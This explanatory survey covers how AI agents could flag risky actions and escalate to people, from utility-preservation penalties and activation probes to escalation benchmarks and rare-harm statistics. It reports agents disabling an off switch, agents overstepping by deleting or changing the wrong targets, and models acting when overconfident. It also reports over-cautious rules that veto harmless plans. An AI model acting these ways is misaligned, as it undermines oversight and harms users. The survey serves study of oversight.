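Attainable utility preservation measures how much an action changes what the agent could still achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent its main reward R and a set of auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue. For each auxiliary goal i, the agent learns Q_i(s, a), the total reward it could collect for that goal after taking action a in state s. It compares this with Q_i(s, ∅), the amount it could collect after doing nothing for one step:

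penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

To make the penalty independent of the units, the agent divides it by a scale, the sum of the values Q_i(s, ∅). It then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s),

where λ sets how cautious it is. The next table uses invented values for the agent that received the request to clean up old branches.

| Auxiliary goal | Value after doing nothing | After deleting local branches | After deleting remote branches |
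|---|---|---|---|
| Finish a feature stored on an old branch | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Release the current version | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Store more files on the server | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Deleting the local branches has a penalty of 1, and deleting the remote ones has a penalty of 9 + 0 + 4 = 13. Both penalties are divided by a scale of 25. If either deletion earns a main reward of 1 and λ is 0.67, as in the experiments, the local deletion scores 0.97 and the remote one 0.65, so the agent deletes the local branches. But if only the remote deletion earns the reward, the agent carries it out, because 0.65 is better than the zero it gets for doing nothing. A flagger could use the scaled penalties directly, here 0.04 and 0.52, and ask a person about any action above a threshold such as 0.3. These penalties measure the amount of change rather than the likelihood of harm.

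The penalty also counts improvements, which is why the extra storage space adds 4. Turner and colleagues chose this because a penalty that counted only losses would permit an agent to disable its off switch. If an agent does nothing when it is about to be shut down, it can achieve almost nothing afterwards, so disabling the switch would count as a large improvement.

They tested the method in five small grid worlds. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. The full version, which looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, avoided these side effects and passed two tests for perverse incentives. A simpler version, which had no model, disabled the switch. Its penalty for doing so was only 1, because it compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable the switch. The penalty would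 have been 250 if it had compared disabling the switch with being shut down.

Five random auxiliary goals were enough in these tests. Turner and colleagues explain that goals tend to depend on the same things, so a crate stuck in a corner interferes with many of them. This result is striking for anyone looking for a source of risk flags, because nobody had to specify that crates or people matter. However, the method still needs a description of the world that includes the crates and people. An agent that emails a customer list to the wrong address barely changes its own ability to achieve anything, so random goals about files and servers would not reveal the leak. Turner and colleagues speculate that a few goals related to the task would work in more realistic settings, but somebody would have to choose those goals.

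Designers also choose what to compare each action with. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it has a reason to stop a clock, because the moving hands count as a change. If it compares the world with one in which it had never acted, it may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems. The value of λ also affects which actions are worth taking. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and makes every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. With λ at 0.67 this is 0.33, and with λ above 1 the agent never finishes. In the branch example, λ would have to exceed 1.92 to make the remote deletion worse than doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends the penalty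 to scores from any kind of overseer, such as a smaller language model, but the designer still chooses the baseline action.

### Plans with an objectionable part

Steven Byrnes, who proposed the written criteria for plans discussed earlier, also suggests flagging plans that an AI system is conflicted about. His suggestion applies to systems that work somewhat like a human brain. Such a system builds each plan from familiar parts and predicts a reward for each part, based on experience. Byrnes calls the system conflicted when it predicts a very high reward for one part of a plan and a very negative one for another. In the trolley problem, for example, "I will save lives" is appealing and "I will directly cause someone's death" is repellent, though both describe the same action. Developers could build a detector that monitors these predictions and raises a flag when they conflict.

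How the system combines the predictions decides whether the objection has any effect. The values below are invented.

| Plan | Predictions for its parts | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old remote branches | does what the user asked: +8; tidies the repository: +5; destroys a colleague's work: −10 | −10 | +1 | +8 |
| List the old branches | +1; +1; +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The mean is the same for both plans, so it doesn't show the conflict. The maximum doesn't reflect the objection at all. With the minimum, any part can veto a plan, and Byrnes calls this end of the range the most conservative. If doing nothing scores 0, the system would list the branches but not delete them.

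A veto alone makes the system drop the plan without alerting anyone to the problem, even when a short question would have shown that the colleague had finished with the branch. Byrnes also describes an alternative in which developers pause the system, suppress one side of the conflict and observe what the system then thinks of, and do the same for the other side. They choose the result they prefer and write that choice into the system's reward predictions. The procedure requires interpretability tools.

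Longer plans are also more likely to be vetoed without good reason. If each harmless part has a 1% chance of drawing an unfounded objection, independently of the others, the minimum rule rejects about 40% of harmless plans with 50 parts. Byrnes acknowledges that a detector needs a threshold, and that a badly chosen one either stops the system from acting or lets important conflicts through.

Learning may gradually remove the objection as well. Suppose deleting branches brings a reward of 5 each time because nobody notices the damage. If the system moves every part's prediction a tenth of the way towards the reward after each deletion, the prediction of −10 rises to about −0.2 after ten deletions. Byrnes suspects that human brains push the parts of a thought towards agreement in a similar way. He thinks the detector should still work in such a system, though he isn't certain.

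The proposal mainly requires that the system already have mostly good values. A system that never learned to care about colleagues' work makes no negative prediction that could be detected, so it deletes the branches without inner conflict. Byrnes assumes the system starts with something like a helpful person's psychology and leaves open how to create it.

### When neither option is better

The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and bring in a person to help. She calls a choice hard when its options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper, gives the example of choosing between becoming a commercial lawyer and becoming a philosopher.

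This differs from a tie because a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would break a tie, but it wouldn't settle the matter for most people who find the choice hard. A machine that gives every option a single score can't represent this. If both careers score 7.0, the higher salary raises law to 7.1 and the machine picks it.

Chang distinguishes hard choices from uncertainty, options that nobody can compare and vague concepts. Chang argues that how the options relate to each other never makes a coin flip permissible in a hard choice, whereas it doesn't rule one out in the other cases. This distinction makes hard choices difficult to detect. A machine could check whether its ranking reverses when it gives slightly more weight to salary or to intellectual freedom, but the ranking would also reverse if the weights were merely vague, so the machine would need another way to tell a hard choice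 from vagueness.

Hard choices and dangerous actions overlap only partly. Deleting a branch that a colleague needs is clearly worse than keeping it, so the branch command is not a hard choice once the facts are known. An article in Tech Policy Press that draws on Chang's work discusses whether scarce health resources should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most. It argues that whether to delegate a decision to an AI system depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, not on the stakes. The cost rule leaves out this reason to ask a person, because it assumes that one answer is right and that the person is more likely to find it.

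For the same reason, nobody can calibrate a flag for hard choices against outcomes. People can check later whether deleting a branch destroyed someone's work, but no later event shows that treating the worst off first was correct.

### Asking a model that has read about accidents

Language models are trained on many accounts of lost data, fraud and medical errors, so one can simply ask a model whether an action is dangerous. Written principles can direct how the model uses this knowledge. For example, a model can apply the principle "treat shared data as other people's work" to branches, databases and shared folders, which the principle doesn't mention, because it has learned what these are for. Overman and Bayati note that earlier work on Constitutional AI, in which a model gives feedback based on written principles, showed that such principles can partly replace continuous human judgement.

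Asking a large model about everything takes a lot of computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, test a way to use the same knowledge with less computation. While a language model processes text, it produces internal values called activations. A probe is a very small classifier that computes a score from these values. Their probe predicts whether a conversation is high-stakes, meaning that the model's response could have substantial real-world consequences.

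Another language model, GPT-4o, generated the training data. It invented pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations and wrote messages that people might send in them, varying the tone, length and language. GPT-4o then rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10. McKenzie and colleagues did not define "high-stakes" in the rating prompt and told the model to "use your prior knowledge to make the best judgement". They discarded messages with middling ratings or low confidence, which left about 8,000. They trained the probe only on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers.

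They tested the probe on six other datasets, also labelled by GPT-4o, including medical conversations, posts about mental health and requests to models that use tools. The probe's average AUC was 0.916, compared with 0.929 when they asked Llama-3.3-70B whether the conversation was high-stakes. The probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per word fragment, while asking Llama-3.3-70B needs about 140 billion, over eight million times as many. This comparison assumes that Llama is already answering the user, so producing its activations takes no extra computation.

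The probe was much weaker when false alarms had to be rare. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best of the language models caught 55%. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43, miss 57 and raise 99 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend setting its false-alarm rate at perhaps 20% to 40% and using it as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a larger model.

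Some of the probe's mistakes came from single words. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed "emergency". It could also miss talk of "responsible money laundering", or a request for help with harassment that followed a request for a holiday itinerary. The training data may have contributed to these mistakes, since a classifier that only counted words sorted 88.9% of that data correctly. But the probe did far better than word counts on the other datasets, so it was not relying on vocabulary alone.

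Other mistakes came from missing context. Quoting a share price is harmless in most conversations but matters a great deal if an automated trading service relies on the answer, and it may not be clear from the text which case applies. Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used noticeably improved its results, and with more examples it outperformed the best language model in the comparison.

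The probe's scores were poorly calibrated, as were those of the language models that McKenzie and colleagues prompted or fine-tuned. On most datasets, the probe's scores were too low compared with GPT-4o's ratings. Even with better calibration, the score would be closer to a rough indication of L, the size of the loss if something goes wrong, than to p, the probability of harm that the cost rule needs. A conversation about chest pain, for example, is high-stakes even if the model gives excellent advice. Combined with a separate estimate of p, the score could help a scheme to ask a person about a 1% risk in a hospital but not in a recipe.

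### Who decided what counts as risky?

The probe learned which conversations are high-stakes from GPT-4o, which learned this from text that people wrote and further training that people designed. Other flaggers have a similar history. Something else must have determined how a flagger decides which actions deserve a flag. If every such decision needed an earlier one of the same kind, the chain would never end.

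In practice, it ends with people. The table shows where their judgement enters each source of risk flags.

| Source of the flag | What raises a flag | Where human judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Lists and limits | An action is on a forbidden list, missing from a permitted one or over a limit | The lists and limits |
| Written criteria for plans | A plan resembles a forbidden description | The descriptions and the cut-off |
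| Criticality score | A command scores above the threshold | Labelled commands, the list of valued objects and votes on the threshold |
| The Blocker in Atari games | A move resembles those a person blocked | The definition of a catastrophe and hours of labels |
| Planner and supervisor trained together | People dislike the predicted consequences | Ratings of plans and answers |
| Learner that says "I don't know" | The remaining hypotheses disagree | The list of hypotheses |
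| Inverse reward design | A possible reward makes a route bad | The written reward, the training maps and the features of the terrain |
| Off-switch game | The person's decision is worth more than the question costs | The person's decision and the robot's starting beliefs about what the person wants |
| Agents that delegate to a mentor | The agent's models suggest that the mentor would avoid an action or achieve more | The mentor's behaviour and the starting probabilities |
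| Asking in unfamiliar situations | The nearest recorded case is too different | The mentor's answers and the similarity measure |
| Order of events | The earlier state seldom returns | The description of a state and the threshold |
| Attainable utility preservation | An action greatly changes what the agent could achieve | The auxiliary goals or the state description behind random ones, the baseline action and λ |
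| Conflict within a plan | Its parts have opposed reward predictions | The system's starting values and the threshold |
| Hard choices | Neither option is better and they are not equal | The values used to compare the options |
| Language model asked about danger | The model judges an action dangerous | The training text, the question and any written principles |
| Activation probe | The activations resemble those for high-stakes text | GPT-4o's training text, the instructions for writing and rating examples, and the choice of concept |

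No design could leave the last column empty. Suppose two companies have identical repositories, but one regards its old branches as rubbish and the other has to keep them for its auditors. A flagger that receives only the commands, the files and the order of past events will be wrong about one of the companies, because these are the same for both and only their needs differ.

This shows that a flagger depends on people, but the dependence need not be circular. One sentence in the agent's instructions, "we keep old branches for the auditors", would be enough for the flagger to tell the two companies apart. Its writer need not foresee the delete command or know that the agent will build a pattern that matches too many branches. The dependence would be circular if people had to judge every risky action before the flagger could recognise any. With most of the sources in the table, the flagger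 can instead derive many specific flags from a small or general judgement. Once somebody has decided what counts as the same state, for example, the flagger can use the order of events to identify thousands of irreversible actions that nobody listed.

The sources differ in how much human input they use and when people provide it. The Blocker for Pong needed about four hours of new labels. The probe needed almost none, but only because GPT-4o had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Pretrained knowledge therefore depends on more human judgement than any other source in the table. People wrote down most of that judgement for other purposes, and pretrained knowledge can be wrong wherever they were wrong or wrote nothing.

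A system that relies on its own values to detect that it is about to do something bad comes close to circularity. Byrnes's detector can catch a mostly well-meaning system that is tempted by a harmful plan, but it can't help a system with bad values, because it only works if the system already has good ones. Irreversibility doesn't have this problem, since whether a deleted database can be recovered doesn't depend on the agent's values.

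The other is a flagger tested only against the source that trained it. The probe can inherit GPT-4o's oversights, and a test that uses GPT-4o's labels will not reveal them. McKenzie and colleagues recognised this risk and labelled 20 examples from each of the six test datasets by hand. They agreed with GPT-4o on whether the stakes were high or low in about 87% of cases, and with each other in about 78%. The sample is small, and people who share GPT-4o's blind spots would not find them. Records of what happened after real actions would be a more independent check, although someone would still have to decide which outcomes to record as harm.

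## How well language models judge when to escalate

Records of what people decided offer a check on a language model's judgement that doesn't depend on another model's labels. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju built their experiments on four sets of such records: hotel bookings that guests kept or cancelled, loan applications that a lender accepted or rejected, Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers marked as toxic or not, and film ratings, from which they made pairs and asked which film a given user preferred. They tested eight models, two from each of four families. (A fifth dataset, on ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, served only as a side check. The models escalated most of those cases whatever evidence they had.)

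Each test has two turns. In the first, the model reads a case and predicts the outcome. It usually also gets a hint about how reliable the prediction is, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. In the second, the model sees its prediction and chooses whether to act on it or escalate to a person. Because the model gets the likely accuracy from the hint, its choice mainly shows how cautious it is.

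This gives two numbers, the model's implicit threshold and its self-estimated accuracy. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model escalates 70% of cases when the hint gives an accuracy of 60%, and 30% when it gives 90%. A straight line through these points reaches 50% escalation at an accuracy of 75%, which is the implicit threshold. If the model escalates 20% of cases when there is no hint, the same line shows that it behaves as if it were right 97.5% of the time, which is its self-estimated accuracy. If it is really right 78% of the time, it is overconfident by 19.5 points.

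| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if it were certain to be right. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompt didn't say how bad an error is compared with a question. Under the cost rule, 53% suits errors that are about twice as bad as a question, and 91% suits errors that are about eleven times as bad. But neither model family nor size predicts the threshold, so a team that replaces GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini makes its system far less likely to escalate, even with the same instructions.

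The self-estimates were also poor. The eight models were right 75% to 80% of the time on average but behaved as if they were right 76% to 97% of the time. Of 304 combinations of model and case type, 201 showed overconfidence. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80%, close to its actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan applications and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some Wikipedia comments. It would therefore refer loans it could have handled and act alone on comments it misjudged, and subtracting its average bias of two points would not correct either problem.

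The individual gaps are rough estimates, because the method assumes that removing the hint changes only the model's belief about its accuracy. A model might also escalate more often just because it has less evidence.

### Applying the rule without knowing the odds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, so a model should act only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. They counted how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating, given the accuracy in the hint.

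| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone didn't help Qwen3.5-9B, because it improved the predictions but also made the model escalate less. Giving the model the costs without reasoning hardly helped either. Both models did best when they were given the costs and could reason about them.

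Further training worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result exceeds 1. They used three of the datasets and cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model chose correctly in at least 98% of cases on every dataset, and in every case on film preferences, which it had not trained on.

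Without the hint that gave the probability of being right, the model's score fell to about 84%, and even that overstates its ability. The model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. If it always assumed 80%, it would act at a cost ratio of 2, where the threshold is 50%, and escalate at a ratio of 20, where the threshold is 95%. Both choices are right for most cases, whatever the exact accuracy. At a ratio of 4 the exact accuracy matters, and there the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned to apply the rule but not to estimate how likely it was to be right, which an agent about to delete a set of branches would have to do without a hint.

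### Keeping the costs out of the estimate

Ordinary code can apply a threshold without any training, so a team might ask the model only for the probability. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this division of labour on exam questions. A right answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost up to 100 points, depending on the prompt. Under the cost rule, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. On a set of very hard questions, the models answered almost every question, however large the penalty, and their stated confidence barely changed.

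When Wang and colleagues used code to apply the threshold to each model's stated confidence, the average score under high penalties improved for all ten models in the comparison. Yet all ten scores stayed below zero, the score a system would get by declining every question. Even a perfect decision rule can't make up for extreme overconfidence, and GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence was typically 84 percentage points above its accuracy.

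Telling a model the costs of errors can also distort its probability estimates. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026), four AI code reviewers judged 720 proposed software changes, half of which had failed their tests. The reviewers estimated the probability of failure and decided whether to accept or reject each change. One prompt treated both kinds of error as equally costly. Another made accepting a bad change ten times as costly as rejecting a good one, and stated the resulting threshold for rejection, a 1/11 (9.1%) probability of failure. The code and other evidence were identical under both prompts, so the estimates should not have changed, but they moved by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the reviewer.

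Most of this movement is noise, since the reviewers also gave different answers when they received the same prompt twice. Subtracting the noise leaves two to seven points, and for one reviewer, DeepSeek, the remainder could be zero. But when the threshold is 9.1%, a few points can reverse a decision. Three of the four reviewers reported a lower risk on average when the penalty for accepting a bad change increased, whereas a cautious reviewer would report a higher one. Mistral often repeated the exact threshold as its probability. It did so in 37 of one set of 80 cases, but never in the matching cases where the prompt didn't contain the threshold.

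The ten-to-one prompt worsened the reviewers' decisions more than their probabilities. Each software issue had one good and one bad change, so rejecting both carried a penalty of 1 for losing the good change. With that prompt, the reviewers' decisions carried penalties of between 1.4 and 3.7 per issue. When Kudum and colleagues instead applied the ten-to-one threshold in code to the probabilities from the prompt that weighted both errors equally, the penalty fell to between 1.0 and 1.13.

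This seems to contradict the escalation experiments, where cost information helped. The difference is probably that the hint in those experiments already supplied the probability, so the model had no estimate of its own to distort. If the model has to estimate the probability itself, it is safer to ask for the estimate before mentioning any costs and to handle the threshold in code.

That separation works only if the estimate is useful. Kudum and colleagues built such a system, which combined each reviewer's probability with a score from another model. When both errors were weighted equally, it accepted about 60% of the changes and did better than rejecting everything. When wrongly accepting a change was weighted ten times as heavily as wrongly rejecting one, it rejected them all. The best reviewer's probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.222, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every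 time, so they contained little information for any rule to use.

### Why calibration limits the damage

In Shaikh's analysis, a small language model can hand its task to a larger one partway through. As it works, it updates an estimate of its chance of success. Signs of uncertainty in its output, such as several next words being almost equally likely, are only evidence about that chance. Records of past successes and failures are needed to determine how much each sign should change the estimate, because a model can be confidently wrong.

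Suppose an error carries a penalty of 100, handing over to a larger model carries a penalty of 30, and the larger model is right 90% of the time. Handing over then has an expected penalty of 40, including 10 for the larger model's errors. Ignoring any penalty for further computation, the small model should hand over once its chance of success drops below 60%. That chance starts at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and then the model hesitates twice. If each hesitation is three times as common in failing attempts as in successful ones, the odds fall to 4 to 9, a 31% chance of success. But if the system has learned that hesitation is only 1.5 times as common in failing attempts, it estimates 64% and continues. The expected penalty is then 69 instead of 40.

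The estimate was off by 33 percentage points, so by Shaikh's bound the excess was at most 33. The bound holds because the excess depends on the distance from the true probability to the threshold, and when a decision is wrong, the estimate is at least that far from the true probability. A better estimate would have helped here, but a better decision rule would not have.

The estimate improves predictably with enough labelled attempts. In Shaikh's analysis, the upper bound on the excess loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many. The analysis assumes that successive signs are independent given the attempt's outcome, which doesn't hold for real text. A first trial with two small coding models confirmed two of three predictions, including that the estimate separates successes from failures better as the work proceeds. Tests can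 easily supply these labels for code, but not for destructive commands.

### Judging an action and carrying it out

These experiments give the model a choice between going ahead and holding back, but an agent at work has to notice for itself that there is a question to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared the two situations. Ten models first judged proposed actions, such as moving a generated file to the trash or deleting it permanently after the user had said to clean up the downloads folder. They were then given the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, including one for asking the user.

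Every model asked less often when carrying out tasks than when judging proposed actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements and 4.2% of its tasks. The comparison doesn't establish why, because the task setting also hid the proposed action and left out any mention of permission. The judgements were also unstable, with equivalent wordings of the question changing how often one model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points.

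The models did respond to danger, choosing to go ahead less often when an action became irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. When the prompt contained an explicit rule about what needed approval, the three models that Pochampally tested followed it with at least 97% accuracy. As with the cost rule, these models were much better at following an instruction about when to ask than at working it out for themselves.

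Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested agents on 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting stale branches. They varied how precisely the request named its target, how clear its purpose was, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared or production system. The agents ran without approval prompts, mostly on smaller models. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was contained and in 64.0% when it could spread. When they acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 56% to 68% of runs, depending on the agent.

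The precision of the request made a much larger difference. Among runs where the agents acted, 67.9% ended safely when the request named a unique target, compared with 8.6% when the request was vaguest. The agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but not as the possible damage grew. Ji and colleagues explain that an unclear target leads to an obvious question, such as which of three branches the user means. A dangerous command with a clear target has no missing information, so nothing prompts the agent to ask.

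*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 263 tasks with a version in which one detail is changed so that the agent should refuse or ask. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, while choosing at random would succeed in at most 25%. The models were no more careful when a task would have changed something, holding back correctly in 58.5% of those tasks and in 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. On pairs where the altered version involved high stakes, the models' scores ranged from 6.7% to 53.3%.

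Some agents asked too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When the warning appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received it in a tool's output. A question asked after an irreversible step can't prevent that step, so a test that counts questions without checking their timing will overstate an agent's caution.

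Asking for missing information appears to be trainable. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of a set of coding and database tasks and let agents question a simulated person. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the details, and 39.3% when it had to ask for them. It asked about 61% of the gaps, while GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14%. A smaller model trained to ask about more gaps with fewer irrelevant questions asked better questions and got better results, even on the kind of task it had not trained on. The trainers could reward good questions because they had planted the gaps. Training an agent to stop before harm would similarly need many tasks with known dangers.

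### Why counting the questions is not enough

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users interrupt more partly because they check fewer steps in advance, letting it run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, twice the rate of new users. On the most complex tasks, according to the software vendor Cosmic, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%.

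These figures don't show how well an agent judges when to stop. Suppose two agents each take 1,000 turns, ten of them dangerous, and each stop 164 times. Their stop rates would be identical even if one stopped before all ten dangerous turns and the other before none of them. Measuring calibration would require a stated probability for each turn and a record of what happened. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

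The reasons for stopping also have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's sample, Claude stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather test results or other diagnostic information in 21%, and to request credentials or access in 12%. It stopped to seek approval before an action in only 11%. A user's interruption doesn't prove that Claude should have asked, because 17% of interruptions happened when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others happened when the user had enough help to continue alone.

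### Confidence in being right is not an estimate of harm

An agent may be 99% sure which branches the user wants to delete, and be right, while there is a 30% chance that a colleague still needs one of them. The agent has to use the 30% figure when it applies the cost rule.

Nearly all the calibration results above concern the first number. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measure whether a prediction matches a recorded decision, Wang and colleagues measure whether an exam answer is correct, and Shaikh measures whether a model will complete its task. Kudum and colleagues come closest to measuring harm, because a bad software change can do damage, but the reviewers estimated only whether the change would fail its tests, and a change that passes every test can still leak customer data.

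The benchmarks that vary stakes and reversibility record whether the agent asks a person before acting, but not how likely it thinks harm is. If an agent ignores a danger, it may have missed it, or it may have recognised it and gone ahead anyway. An agent that missed the danger needs better estimates of harm, while one that recognised it needs a better rule for using those estimates.

Models also rate risk directly, but nobody checks the ratings against outcomes. Anthropic had Claude score the risk of almost a million agent actions from 1 to 10, and says the scores are more useful for comparing actions than for interpreting any single one. A team therefore can't use a score of 4 to decide whether an action lies above a 5% threshold. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) uses no number. One of its prompts tells an agent to quit if it "cannot rule out negative consequences" for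 any action it might take next, or doesn't know enough to judge them. This directs the agent's attention to harm, but taken literally it sets the threshold at zero, so almost no action would pass.

None of these studies compares an agent's estimate of the probability of harm, given before it acts, with the harm that follows. Ji and colleagues already record whether the agent changed something it should have left alone in each run, so they could make this comparison by also asking the agent for a probability before every command. Such errors are common enough in their benchmark to count within an afternoon, whereas an agent in ordinary use may work for months before it destroys anything important.

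## Calibration when the harm is rare or cannot be undone

Suppose an agent has deleted a thousand old branches and nobody has lost any work. That record is encouraging, but an agent with a 0.1% chance of doing harm on each deletion would still have a 37% chance of deleting a thousand branches without harm. A longer clean record is stronger evidence of safety, and the record needs to be longer when the possible harm is worse.

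### The rule of three

If each of n independent trials has a probability p of doing harm, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest risk that is still plausible after a clean record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the rule of three is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. A thousand deletions without harm show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without harm. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the rule to medical statistics, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned in 1983 against treating zero observed events as zero risk.

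Under the cost rule, an agent may act alone when the risk of harm is below c/L, where c is the burden of asking a question and L is the loss from the harm. If the only evidence is a record without harm, it takes about 3L/c trials to show that the risk is that low. In the table, c is two minutes.

| Proposed action | Loss if it does harm (minutes) | Threshold for asking | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
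| Restart a shared test server | 30 | 6.7% | 45 |
| Delete old remote branches | 200 | 1% | 300 |
| Erase a database that takes weeks to rebuild | 20,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| Reconfigure the only backup system | 10,000,000 | 0.00002% | 15,000,000 |

The flags that matter most are the hardest to calibrate because larger potential losses require more evidence, but the actions that could cause them are usually rare. For example, a busy team might restart its test server 45 times in a month, while no company will reconfigure its only backup system 15 million times.

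A record with no harms also gives only an upper limit on the risk. Checking whether a stated risk of one in a million is accurate requires counting actual harms. Estimating a rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 harmful outcomes, which at one in a million means about 100 million trials.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety tests of language models. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test, its rate of harmful answers is probably below 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass the test only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. But a model with a rate of 0.1% would pass 59% of the time, and one with 0.01% would pass 95% of the time.

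### From aircraft to agents

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Software that just meets this limit runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails, so waiting for one failure would take over 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

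They also examined a shortcut, in which engineers repair each fault they find, plot how the failure rate falls and extend the trend. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs. But the last of those faults would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

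Agents are easier to test than aircraft in that they can be tested much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli note that a system may be testable if it rarely receives inputs and engineers can speed up the tests in this way. A coding agent might face a dangerous decision once a day, but a team can run many copies of it in simulated repositories. If a trial takes one minute, three million trials take 50,000 hours, or about two days when split across 1,000 copies.

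However, those trials are hardly independent. Suppose the team wrote 3,000 scenarios and ran each one 1,000 times. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, three million trials are worth only about 30,000 independent ones. A clean record then limits the risk to roughly one in 10,000 rather than one in a million.

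A clean record is also harder to interpret when harm takes several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must pass four stages to complete a dangerous task. Testers start it ten times at each stage, and it fails all 40 times. An agent with an 8.8% chance of success at each stage would still fail all 40 times in 2.5% of such tests. At that rate, an agent that has to start again after every failure can make 169 attempts before its chance of completing the task could exceed 1%. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it can make only 10. A team that lets an agent retry from where it stopped therefore needs much more evidence of safety.

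### Blocked actions leave no outcome

Even common harms are hard to count once a flagger is in use, because no one sees whether a blocked action would have done harm. Suppose a flagger rates 1,000 actions at 20%, and 200 of them would do harm, so its ratings are calibrated. The reviewer refuses 180 of those 200 and approves everything else. Of the 820 actions that go ahead, 20 do harm, which is 2.4%. A team that compares the ratings with these outcomes will conclude that the ratings are about eight times too high. If the team then rescales 20% to 2.4%, and the agent asks only when the rating is above 5%, the agent will stop asking about such actions and a fifth of them will do harm.

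Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps someone in jail before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have missed the court date or committed another crime. The people a court releases are not a random sample, so their outcomes give a biased picture of how well a risk score works.

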